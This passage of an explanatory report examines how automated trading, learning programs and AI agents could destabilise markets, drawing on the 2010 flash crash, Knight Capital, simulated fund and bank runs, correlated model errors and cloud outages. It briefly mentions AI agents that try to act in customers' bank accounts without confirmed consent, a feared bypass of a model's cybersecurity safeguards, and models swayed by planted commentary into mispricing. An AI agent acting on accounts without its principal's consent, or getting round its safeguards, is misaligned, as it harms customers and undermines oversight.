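Five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He later admitted spoofing on the day of the crash. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept between $170 million and more than $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market, 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the exchange's order book. The program changed the orders over 81,000 times to avoid selling, and cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall.

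The original investigators had missed this. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, said they had every order but did not look for spoofing, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015).

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His orders were several price steps away from the best offer, and they found that orders that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that some programs withdrew in response to his orders. Headlines went further than the court order, which finds that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers, but not that he alone caused the crash.

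Each suspected cause had also been present on calmer days. Investors had sold as many E-minis in a single day twice in the previous year, high-frequency firms traded every day, and Sarao tried to manipulate the price tens of thousands of times over five years. This suggests that the market's condition mattered more than any single trigger. Aldrich and colleagues compare the market to a physical system near a critical point, where any of millions of small actions might have set off the fall. In the formula, such a market has an *f* close to 1.

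Even the cause of the recovery is uncertain. The regulators credit the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in the New York fund were arriving increasingly late, and that prices began to recover soon after the data feed started labeling those reports as late. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers called this finding preliminary.

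### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a single firm's software malfunctioned on a large scale without bringing down the market. A technician at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of American share trading, had failed to install new code on one of eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that, on that server, new orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the function's check on whether an order was already complete, so it kept trading.

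In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The errors moved the prices of 37 of the shares by more than 10%, with Knight accounting for over half the trading in each. But its purchases and sales nearly balanced, so they did not push the whole market in one direction. Other firms did not have the faulty code, so they could keep trading and profit from the mistaken prices. Knight's loss on a share gave its rivals no reason to sell, which kept *f* low.

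Knight's losses also did not spread beyond its shareholders. The SEC refused to widen the rules for cancelling trades, and its chair, Mary Schapiro, said there was no good reason to spread Knight's losses through the market (Financial Planning's *Schapiro: No “Concrete Plan” to Alter Erroneous Trade Rules*). Within days, a group of investors put in $400 million, and two large brokerages began sending orders to Knight again (Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*, 2012). If Knight had gone bankrupt while it owed other firms shares and money, the losses could have spread to them.

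### Price limits since 2010

The United States already had circuit breakers, rules that halt all share trading after a large fall in the market. None took effect on 6 May, because after 2:30 p.m. the rules required a 20% fall in the Dow, more than twice the fall that day. In June 2010 the SEC approved a new kind of circuit breaker for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. It first covered companies in the S&P 500, then more shares and funds from September.

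Schapiro said these circuit breakers, and clearer rules on which trades exchanges could cancel, had helped limit the damage from Knight's errors (CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012)). The breakers gave only partial protection because they did not yet cover the opening minutes of trading, when the errors began.

A broader system called limit up-limit down began to replace them in 2013. It blocks trades outside a moving band around a share's recent average price, usually 5% on either side for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A share trading at $40 can therefore no longer sell for one cent a moment later.

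The bands worked less smoothly on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower. They caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, mostly funds. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading, so some funds fell much further than their holdings.

Market-wide circuit breakers now halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% the market closes for the day. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the index fell 7% on four days but never reached 13%. On one of those days it still closed 12% down. A pause gives buyers time to arrive, but it cannot reverse a fall when investors have good reason to think companies are worth less.

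A badly designed limit can speed up selling. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both took effect twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities dropped the rule. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the market shut. A limit can therefore raise *f* as the price nears it.

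Nobody can know how many crashes the American limits have prevented, but sudden collapses and rebounds have continued in markets that these rules do not cover, including US government bonds in 2014 and the British pound in 2016.

### From fixed rules to agents

At a workshop for European financial regulators in June 2025, the economist Anton Korinek warned of a "risk of the next crash coming from the agent economy". In his slides, *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2025), he attributes this risk to agents being faster and more opaque. He cites flash crashes as a precedent, along with the crash of 1987, when "portfolio insurance" programs sold automatically as prices fell. He gives no date or probability, so his warning is an informed judgement rather than an estimate.

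The behavior of language-model agents is harder to explain than that of the program Waddell & Reed used in 2010. That program followed a fixed rule, which regulators could describe in one sentence. A language model has no such rule, and two copies can act differently on the same information, as Qian's betting agents did. After a crash, investigators might have a complete record of what the agents read and wrote and still not know why they all sold.

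The parallel with AI agents is less clear on speed, because language models are too slow to join in hot-potato trading. For now, agents are more likely to choose what faster programs should sell, or to contribute to a feedback loop that runs over minutes or hours, which would give people more time to step in if they noticed it.

An agent could also be safer than the programs of 2010. Waddell & Reed's program was not instructed to consider the price. A capable agent with the same order might notice a 3% fall in four minutes without any news, stop selling and consult its principal. But caution also emptied the share market that day, when many firms stopped trading at once for good reasons. Agents running on the same model might all decide to wait at the same moment.

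Recovery from an error by AI agents may not be as quick. In 2010, prices recovered within the hour because the companies were worth as much as before and investors still had money to buy. Trading also went through a few exchanges that could pause the market and cancel the worst trades. If agents stop lending to a sound company or cancel their orders with it, the company may run out of cash before anyone finds the error, and no exchange can undo the bankruptcy.

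## A simulated fund run and the speed of bank deposits

An investment fund or a bank can also run out of cash while its investments are sound. In a run, many customers withdraw their money at once because each fears that the others will get out first. This can happen even if none of them is foolish or badly informed.

### Why it can pay to leave first

Suppose a fund holds $100 of assets for 100 investors and lets any of them leave with $1. It keeps no cash, and when it sells in a hurry it gets only 80 cents for each dollar of assets. It must therefore sell $1.25 of assets to pay each investor who leaves, and those who stay bear the 25-cent loss.

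| Investors who leave | Assets sold | Assets left | Left for each investor who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $100 | $1.00 |
| 20 | $25 | $75 | $0.94 |
| 40 | $50 | $50 | $0.83 |
| 60 | $75 | $25 | $0.63 |
| 80 | $100 | $0 | nothing |

Now suppose the remaining assets will grow by 10%. An investor who stays gets $1.10 if everyone else stays too, but only 92 cents if 40 others leave. An investor should stay if they expect 26 or fewer others to leave, and otherwise take the dollar.

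Either expectation can make itself true. If all 100 investors expect calm, they stay and each earns 10 cents. If all of them expect a run, they rush to leave, and the first 80 get their dollar while the last 20 get nothing, even though the fund owns the same assets in both cases. Diamond and Dybvig described this problem for banks in 1983. As with the price falls in the flash crash, each departure encourages the next, but customers can start this loop merely by worrying that others will leave.

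### Thirty investors in a fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues put AI agents into a game of this kind. The European Central Bank published the study in May 2026 as a working paper and a short summary.

The simulated fund has 50 investors. Twenty always stay, and 30 AI agents choose whether to leave. The fund faces the same 20% discount as in the example above. An agent that leaves gets $1. If *W* agents leave, each investor who stays gets:

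(50 − 1.25*W*) ÷ (50 − *W*) × 2*θ*

The fraction is the amount left per investor after the hurried sales. *θ* stands for economic fundamentals, meaning how well the fund's investments will do. The researchers tried 25 values of *θ* from 0.4 to 1.

When *θ* is below 0.5, agents should leave no matter what the others do. Above about 0.77, they should stay even if all the other agents leave. In between, the right choice depends on how many others leave. At 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves, exactly $1.00 if 20 others leave, and $0.79 if all 29 do.

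Anand and colleagues also ran a version with default risk, in which *θ* is the probability that the fund doubles its remaining money. If it doesn't, investors who stay get nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average should make the same choices.

### The hot stove

Some of the agents used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as Dou and colleagues' trading programs. Without default risk, these agents all left when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher, a threshold close to the ideal of 0.5. They behaved as if each assumed that every other agent was equally likely to leave or stay.

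With default risk, the agents kept leaving until *θ* reached about 0.85. At 0.8, they took $1 each for leaving, although staying would have paid $1.60 on average if they had all stayed, and about $1.05 to a single agent even if the other 29 had left.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. With *θ* at 0.8, it works like this:

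1. Each program keeps one score for leaving and one for staying. If all the agents have been staying, the score for staying is around 1.60. The score for leaving is 1.00.
2. After each round, the program replaces the score for its choice with 0.9 × the old score + 0.1 × the payoff. A default pays nothing, so it cuts the score for staying from 1.60 to 1.44. Five defaults in a row cut it to 0.94.
3. Leaving now has the higher score, so the program leaves. It gets its dollar every time and no longer sees the rounds in which staying would have paid more.
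4. It still stays now and then as a random experiment, but these experiments become rarer as training goes on, so the low score may never recover.
5. Its departures also force the fund to sell assets at a discount. The others then earn less by staying, and a shorter run of bad luck is enough to drive them out too.

When *θ* is 0.8, the probability of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasted 500,000 rounds across the different values of *θ*. The fund investors all end up poorer, unlike the programs in Dou and colleagues' noisy market, which profited from trading cautiously.

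The switching point depended heavily on the size of the loss. It fell by about 20 percentage points, to below 0.77, when a default left investors with 75 cents instead of nothing and the average return stayed the same. Runs were worse when leaving was also risky. In a version where the fund could run out of cash before paying everyone in the queue, the agents kept leaving until *θ* was about 0.95.

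These programs have short memories because the update rule above gives a payoff from 22 rounds ago less than a tenth of the weight of the latest one. A fund manager with decades of records would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Programs that learned more slowly kept staying at 0.8 throughout training, but Anand and colleagues think slower learning only postpones the problem. Constant experimenting would correct the scores, but they consider it unrealistic because training costs money.

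The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the summary of the study, cites an estimate that trading algorithms based on machine learning account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. It does not estimate how many of them use the experiment's learning method, so the experiment is a warning about one crude method and a weak guide to how trading programs in general would behave.

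### Identical models, different expectations

The other agents were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek R1-0528, a language model from 2025. All received the same instructions, and the researchers set the model's randomness to the minimum. Every copy left when fundamentals were weak and stayed when they were strong, and default risk made almost no difference. When fundamentals were in the middle range, some copies left and others stayed.

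The researchers used a language model to sort the agents' written reasoning into types. The agents did the arithmetic correctly. At *θ* = 0.6, for example, they worked out that staying stops being worthwhile once 20 others leave. But they disagreed about what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose what was best for the group. The rest left because they expected the others to play safe, assumed the others were equally likely to stay or leave, or prepared for the worst.

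Such a partial run is milder than a full one, but it still reduces the payout to those who stay. If 15 of the 30 leave at *θ* = 0.6, the rest get $1.07 instead of $1.20. A partial run is also hard to prepare for, because the fund's manager cannot tell whether to keep enough cash for three departures or 20.

Less exact information made the language models more predictable. When each agent received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*, all of them adopted the same kind of rule, leaving if the estimate fell below a cut-off. The theoretical cut-off for this fund is about 0.57. Fewer agents left when the researchers described the same choice without mentioning a fund or money.

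The agents in this game decided once and never saw anyone else leave. In a real run, customers can change their minds many times as they learn of others' withdrawals.

### A bank that failed 27 times out of 35

A newer experiment with repeated decisions had much worse results. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all running on the same language model. In any of 12 rounds, each depositor could withdraw $1 for every dollar deposited or wait until the end for about $1.11. The bank had little cash and got 85 cents on the dollar for assets it sold early. Under these rules, it could survive withdrawals by eight depositors with average balances but not nine.

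The researchers ran the simulation five times with each of seven models. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs, or 77%. They then let depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing.

| Model | Bank survived, no coalition | Bank survived, coalition allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
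| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

DeepSeek made the only model whose bank always survived without a coalition, and it also made the model used in the European study. That study's fairly calm result may therefore reflect the behavior of DeepSeek's models more than that of language models in general.

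The experiment's design probably contributed to the failures. Depositors stated a probability of withdrawing, and the program drew their action at random. A depositor that states 10% in every round has a 72% chance of leaving within 12 rounds. If all 15 did so, about 11 would leave on average, which is enough to make the bank fail. An agent with the same slight doubt in the European game could have chosen to stay. The instructions also reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of danger, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a bank close to failure.

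That does not explain everything, because the depositors' stated probabilities rose towards 53% as the bank weakened. Giving the bank higher returns and more cash did not help much either. It survived only three of 20 runs with four of the models.

Coalitions worked best when they formed early, because a large committed sum gave the remaining depositors a reason to stay. The bank could also pay depositors to commit, but this helped less. The promised payments added to the bank's debts, so it made few offers.

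### Do language models follow the crowd?

Researchers usually study herding with a simpler test, in which an investor gets a private clue about an asset and sees what earlier investors did. An investor who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding. If many do this, one early mistake can spread through the whole group.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a study by Federal Reserve staff, repeated classic experiments of this kind with language models. The models relied mainly on their private clues and followed the crowd less than people do, so Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI investment advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But the models herded when the researchers told them to maximise profit in situations where copying others was profitable, and they had picked up some human biases.

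*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found AI traders calmer than people. Traders in the experiment could buy a share that paid an average dividend of 0.70 per period, or hold cash at 5% interest. Since 14 units of cash also earn 0.70 per period, the share was worth 14 throughout, and any large gap between the price and 14 was easy to spot. The language models kept the price closer to 14 than human traders do, and their bubbles were weaker.

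Two studies from April 2026 complicate this picture. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders expected past price trends to continue, much as people do, and acted on those expectations more consistently than people. The models also showed the disposition effect, selling winners too early and holding on to losers. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put six agents in a market for 50 periods and found that behaviour varied widely between models. It suggests the calm results of earlier experiments may come from testing too few kinds of agent.

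So language models seem less inclined than people to ignore their own information and copy others. That gives some protection against a rumour that spreads only because people see each other panic, but not when the models' own information is false.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. With neutral commentary, the models kept prices close to true value. Each model then received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error grew to five to seven times the baseline. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% under neutral commentary to 42%. The comments also told the models to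 trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they followed instructions, but a forged report about a bank could include the same sort of advice.

### Forty billion dollars in a day

In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in California asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, according to Fu and colleagues. Spread over ten hours, that is about $67 million a minute. The bank collapsed. The requests came that fast even though people had to hear the news, decide what to do and order each transfer.

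Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could remove these delays. An agent might detect that another bank pays more interest, or that its customer's bank looks unstable, and move the money at once. If many customers had similar agents, Barr said, a run could unfold in minutes, faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can step in (Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026)).

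The speed matters because a bank with sound assets can often survive if it has time to borrow against its bonds, look for a buyer, or explain its position to large customers. The bank gets some of that time because customers read the news at different times of day, and it would lose this delay if their agents checked every minute.

Agents may make less difference to the largest depositors than to households and small firms, which rarely check on their banks. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) cites research by Cipriani and others that found run-like outflows at 22 American banks in March 2023. A small number of large depositors drove these runs, mostly at banks with weak finances. Such depositors often have staff who watch their banks closely and can already move millions quickly.

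Barr was describing a danger, and speaking for himself rather than the Federal Reserve. No agent-driven bank run has happened yet, and few agents could start one today because a person usually still has to approve their payments.

He did report that large banks are already finding AI agents that try to act in customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot confirm the customers agreed. He named no banks and gave no numbers. During a run, letting these agents through could help thieves, but blocking them would keep some real customers from their money, and word of that could frighten the rest.

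Barr called for strict identity checks, technical limits on what agents can do, and explicit consent for each action. Requiring customers to approve each transfer when it happened would slow a run back to human speed, but it would also take away much of the convenience of having an agent.

### What deposit insurance changes

Deposit insurance removes the usual reason to run. The United States insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. For an insured customer, the last column of the fund table would read $1.00 in every row, whatever other customers do. Rajan and Ruaño note that full insurance in theory eliminates the run outcome, but they call it a blunt measure that governments mean to use sparingly. In their simulation, which used a language model to imitate human depositors, uninsured depositors withdrew at much higher rates than insured ones.

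Agents could make deposit insurance better at preventing runs. A frightened customer may not know the insurance limit or may not trust the coverage, while an agent can look up the limit and leave insured money where it is. An agent could also divide $1 million among four banks so that insurance covers all of it, and the customer would then have little reason to join a run on any of them.

But insurance does not address the other trigger in Barr's speech, higher interest elsewhere. A household with $20,000 in an account that pays 0.5% earns $100 a year. At 4% it would earn $800, and many people leave their money where it is only because moving it is a nuisance. An agent could move it routinely, and the household would benefit. A bank with $10 billion of such deposits would have to pay $350 million more a year to match the better rate, or lose the deposits.

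If the money leaves quickly, the bank may have to sell long-term assets at a loss, as it would in a run. Its uninsured customers would then have good reason to leave. Insured households looking for better interest could therefore start a run among larger depositors without any rumour. No experiment has tested that sequence, and a bank that raised its rates early might avoid it.

Investment funds lack even the protection of deposit insurance. An agent that holds fund shares for its principal faces much the same choice as the 30 investors in the European experiment.

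## Shared models and cloud providers: one failure, many markets

A fault at a shared supplier can stop many firms at once without anyone reacting to anything, unlike a bank run, in which customers react to each other or to the same news. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November gives two recent examples of such faults, at Google Cloud and Microsoft.

### Two outages in a month

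Google divides its London cloud region into three zones, so that customers can keep working if one fails. Just before 7 a.m. on 20 October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the power to a data centre in one zone. The building normally had two mains feeds, but engineers had disconnected the second for repairs. Batteries carried the load for a few minutes, during which the generators should have started.

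They never did, because the controller measured the voltage on the second feed at a point before the open switch, where the line was still live, and registered the building as having power. A standby controller was there in case the first broke down, but it ran identical logic and produced the same error (Google Cloud, 2026).

The main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. It also affected some customers in the other two zones, partly because work from the failed zone moved there and used up the spare capacity. Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. Some customers of HSBC and Lloyds Banking Group could not log in, and the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales had problems. But The Indian Express' *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions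 across UK banks and websites* (2026) noted that day that not all of these problems had been confirmed as linked to Google.

A firm can depend on Google without knowing it. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked in ITPro how many banks know whether their main and backup suppliers use the same Google infrastructure.

Microsoft's outage began on 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Most users of Exchange Online, its email service, could not open their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a software defect on the gateway servers that users connect through. The defect had been there since July without causing visible trouble. Then maintenance reduced the number of working servers, traffic from the chat service Teams moved onto the same gateway, and demand in North America reached its daily peak.

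Whenever a server froze, its traffic moved to the others, and some of those froze too. If a fifth of the servers fail, each of the rest has to carry 25% more traffic, and if four fifths fail, each has to carry five times the original load. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The flash crash involved the same kind of loop, with falling prices instead of traffic.

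Unlike Google's pair of identical controllers, Microsoft's second gateway has a different design from the first. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that Teams and the file services SharePoint and OneDrive switched to it and recovered earlier. Exchange Online, which needed the backup most, could not switch "for scale reasons", according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), apparently because it was too big.

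During a Microsoft outage, email at Barclays and Deutsche Bank worked only for some staff (Világgazdaság's *A Microsoft leállása miatt faxon és telefonon kereskedtek a pénzpiaci szereplők* (2026)). Traders went back to telephones and fax machines, some banks in Singapore could not complete financing deals, and trade confirmations piled up. The Business Times' *Microsoft outage sends traders back to phones and fax* describes global markets as relatively calm, with S&P 500 futures little changed. The outage slowed paperwork more than trading, though one London broker expected liquidity to suffer if the outage continued.

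Outside finance the damage was greater. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and one consultancy put total losses at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also reported errors in the connectors that link their AI assistants to Microsoft 365. An agent waiting for an emailed invoice would have been stuck even though its own model was working.

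### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A shared model can also disappear because of a government order. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality. The government was concerned about a possible way around Fable's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse, a problem Anthropic called narrow.

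Access began to return on 1 July, nearly three weeks later, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The withdrawal probably did little economic harm, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days (Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*) and Anthropic's other models stayed available. If the withdrawal had come after a year, many more firms would have built the model into their systems. They could have switched to another model, but their agents might have behaved differently. If thousands of firms had chosen the same replacement, all their agents would have changed behaviour on the same day, and the replacement would have had to carry the extra traffic, as the working zones in London did.

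### What concentration does

In their 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked financial firms about their outside AI suppliers. The three most frequently named providers in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. These figures do not measure how much of a firm's work would stop if a provider failed. They are also two years old, and this market changes quickly.

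Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, provides a way to estimate how far the troubles of a few large firms can move a whole economy. The calculation uses the Herfindahl index, *H*, which is the sum of the squares of all the market shares. For 1,000 equal firms, *H* is 1,000 × 0.001², or 0.001. For ten equal firms it is 0.1, and for a monopoly it is 1. If firms' good and bad years are independent of each other, then roughly:

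volatility of the whole = volatility of one firm × √*H*

Gabaix takes 12% as a typical yearly volatility for a large firm. If an economy has 1,000 equal firms, their combined volatility is only about 0.4%, because the firms' good and bad years nearly cancel out. With a concentration index of 0.1, it is 3.8%. Gabaix found that firm-specific shocks to the 100 largest American firms explained about a third of the variation in US output growth.

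A compounding advantage would create systemic risk by concentrating the market in one supplier. Suppose ten AI suppliers start with equal shares, and one reinvests its gains until it has 70% of the market, while the other nine share the rest equally. *H* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the market's volatility rises from 3.8% to 8.5%. The increase occurs because the leader's bad years now affect most of the market, even though no supplier has become less reliable.

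The formula probably understates the damage an outage can do, because it weights each firm by its sales. A bank might spend 1% of its revenue on cloud services and be unable to take payments without them.

### Why 10,000 agents can be worth three

Correlated errors can make a market fail even without concentration, as in the earlier example of 10,000 agents that misjudge a good's value. A formula gives the size of the effect for any number of equally large agents. Let *σ* be the typical error of one agent, *ρ* the correlation between the errors of any two, and *n* the number of agents. The typical error of their average is:

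*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*)

With 10,000 agents, the error is 0.01*σ* if *ρ* is 0, and about 0.55*σ* if *ρ* is 0.3. Adding agents shrinks only the second part of the sum, so the error never falls below *σ*√*ρ*. A group of *n* agents is as accurate as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 10,000 agents are about as accurate as 3.3 independent ones.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that share a model, and argues that backups and monitoring do not remove the risk those agents have in common. The paper shows mathematically that a minimum level of risk can remain despite these safeguards, but it uses illustrative numbers rather than data from a real market.

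Market shares and correlation fit into one formula. For agents of unequal size, *H* takes the place of 1 ÷ *n*:

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × *H*)

| Market | Typical error if *ρ* = 0 | Typical error if *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers, each acting as one agent | 0.32*σ* | 0.61*σ* |
| 10,000 equal suppliers, each acting as one agent | 0.01*σ* | 0.55*σ* |

Replacing ten suppliers with 10,000 would cut the typical error by 97% if their errors were independent, but by only 10% if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. Breaking up a dominant supplier would do little to reduce this risk if its successors all trained similar models on similar data. It would still help against outages, since companies with similar models can run on separate servers.

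An outage also tends to be easier to spot than a shared error. The agents stop, and people usually notice within minutes. But an agent that has misread a company's accounts keeps trading, and if thousands make the same mistake, their agreement may look like evidence that they are right.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

Most evidence on *ρ* comes from tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree about 33% of the time.

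More accurate models also had more similar errors, so buyers who each sensibly choose one of the best models may end up with models that fail together. But better models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose a new generation halves the typical error while the correlation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The floor *σ*√*ρ* then falls from 0.55 to 0.39 times the old typical error. The crowd is more accurate, although a larger share of its remaining error is common to everyone.

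Asking several models and taking a vote may not help much. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model at 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the correct answer, but voting did not reliably select it.

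*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation directly, using agents that forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

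If those correlations held in a very large market, the floor would be 0.82*σ* with one model and 0.63*σ* with several. Using several models would therefore be useful, but it would remove only about a quarter of the error. The correlations may be quite different for prices than for quiz questions, and they could also change with different questions or newer models.

### Forty-eight bags of medium roast

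Agents can also make the same choice without making an error. Search Engine Journal (2026) describes a shopping test from October 2026 that used the catalogue connection Shopify had just opened to agents. The tester searched for six kinds of product, including coffee beans, backpacks and water bottles, and saved the first 20 results for each. Three Claude models then chose one product to buy from the same lists, 50 times per search. The request contained only the search words.

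For coffee, Opus 5 chose the same medium roast 48 times out of 50, calling it the safest choice for a shopper with no stated preferences. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured a dark roast that had the most reviews. Across the six searches, each model mostly repeated itself:

| Model | Average share of choices that went to its favourite product |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 94% |
| Opus 5 | 89% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 67% |

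The three models never all had the same favourite, but two of them agreed in every search. If a million people sent agents running on Opus 5 to buy "coffee beans" from this list, about 960,000 would get the same bag. The roaster would run out, and other roasters with equally good coffee would sell almost nothing. If the developer then released a model that picked a different roaster's coffee as the safe choice, the orders could move overnight.

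The water bottles show that shared data, like shared models, can lead agents to the same choice. Shopify's catalogue listed 447,221 reviews for one bottle, while the seller's own page showed 6,537. The tester could not find out what the larger number counted. Haiku chose that bottle 45 times and Sonnet 39 times, often citing the larger number. Opus never chose it. A wrong number in a widely used catalogue could mislead agents from several companies at once, and agents that saw only the catalogue would have no way to check it.

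This was a small test of three models from one company, with requests much vaguer than most people's. A real agent would probably know its user's budget and taste, and its developer would add instructions. The test therefore measures how similar the choices are before user information and developer instructions make them differ.

### How many trading bots share a model?

The same concern applies to prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* (2026), a river scientist who had never traded before describes building a trading bot with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Citing the analytics platform LayerHub, the scientist writes that AI agents run more than 30% of the wallets on the prediction market Polymarket. The scientist also writes that virtually all such systems depend on the same few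 models, but gives no source.

The commentary cites a survey in which 71% of developers who regularly used AI coding agents used Claude Code. This is evidence of which tool developers use, but it is little evidence of how their programs trade. Two people can use Claude Code to write bots with opposite strategies, and a finished bot may not contain a language model. A shared coding tool could still leave the same bug in many bots, but we can't infer from the survey that they would all sell together.

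Many bots may share a model, since only a few companies make the best ones. To find out whether this matters, a researcher would have to measure how often the bots make the same trades at the same time, after allowing for news that every trader saw.

### Why one supplier may still be safer

Large suppliers can afford engineers, spare equipment and testing that a small bank cannot. Suppose 100 banks each run their own servers, which fail for 48 hours a year at random times. If they all move to one cloud provider that fails for 24 hours a year, each bank's downtime halves.

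But the failures now coincide. When the banks ran their own servers, on average about one bank was down every other hour, and ten were practically never down together. Customers of the failed bank could often use a card from another. With the shared provider, all 100 are down for the same 24 hours. The average customer is better off over the year, but the whole payment system stops working for a day. Which matters more depends on whether the harm grows faster than the number of banks affected. It may not when the only harm is late emails, but it almost certainly does when nobody can pay for food or wages.

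The outages at Google and Microsoft do not show that smaller suppliers would have done better. A small supplier could also misconfigure its generators, but its outage would not make international news. Microsoft's second gateway suggests that a single company can get some of the benefit of variety if it builds its backups differently and makes them large enough to use.

Decisions involve a similar trade-off. Ross and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that society can be worse off when everyone uses the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than the alternatives for each user. Suppose, for example, that three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of sound borrowers, independently of one another. Only one sound borrower in 1,000 then fails to get a loan anywhere. If all three switch to the same, better model, which wrongly rejects only 5%, each lender makes half as many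 of these mistakes. But they all reject the same people, so 50 sound borrowers in 1,000 cannot get a loan, fifty times as many as before.

### How one model can act in many ways

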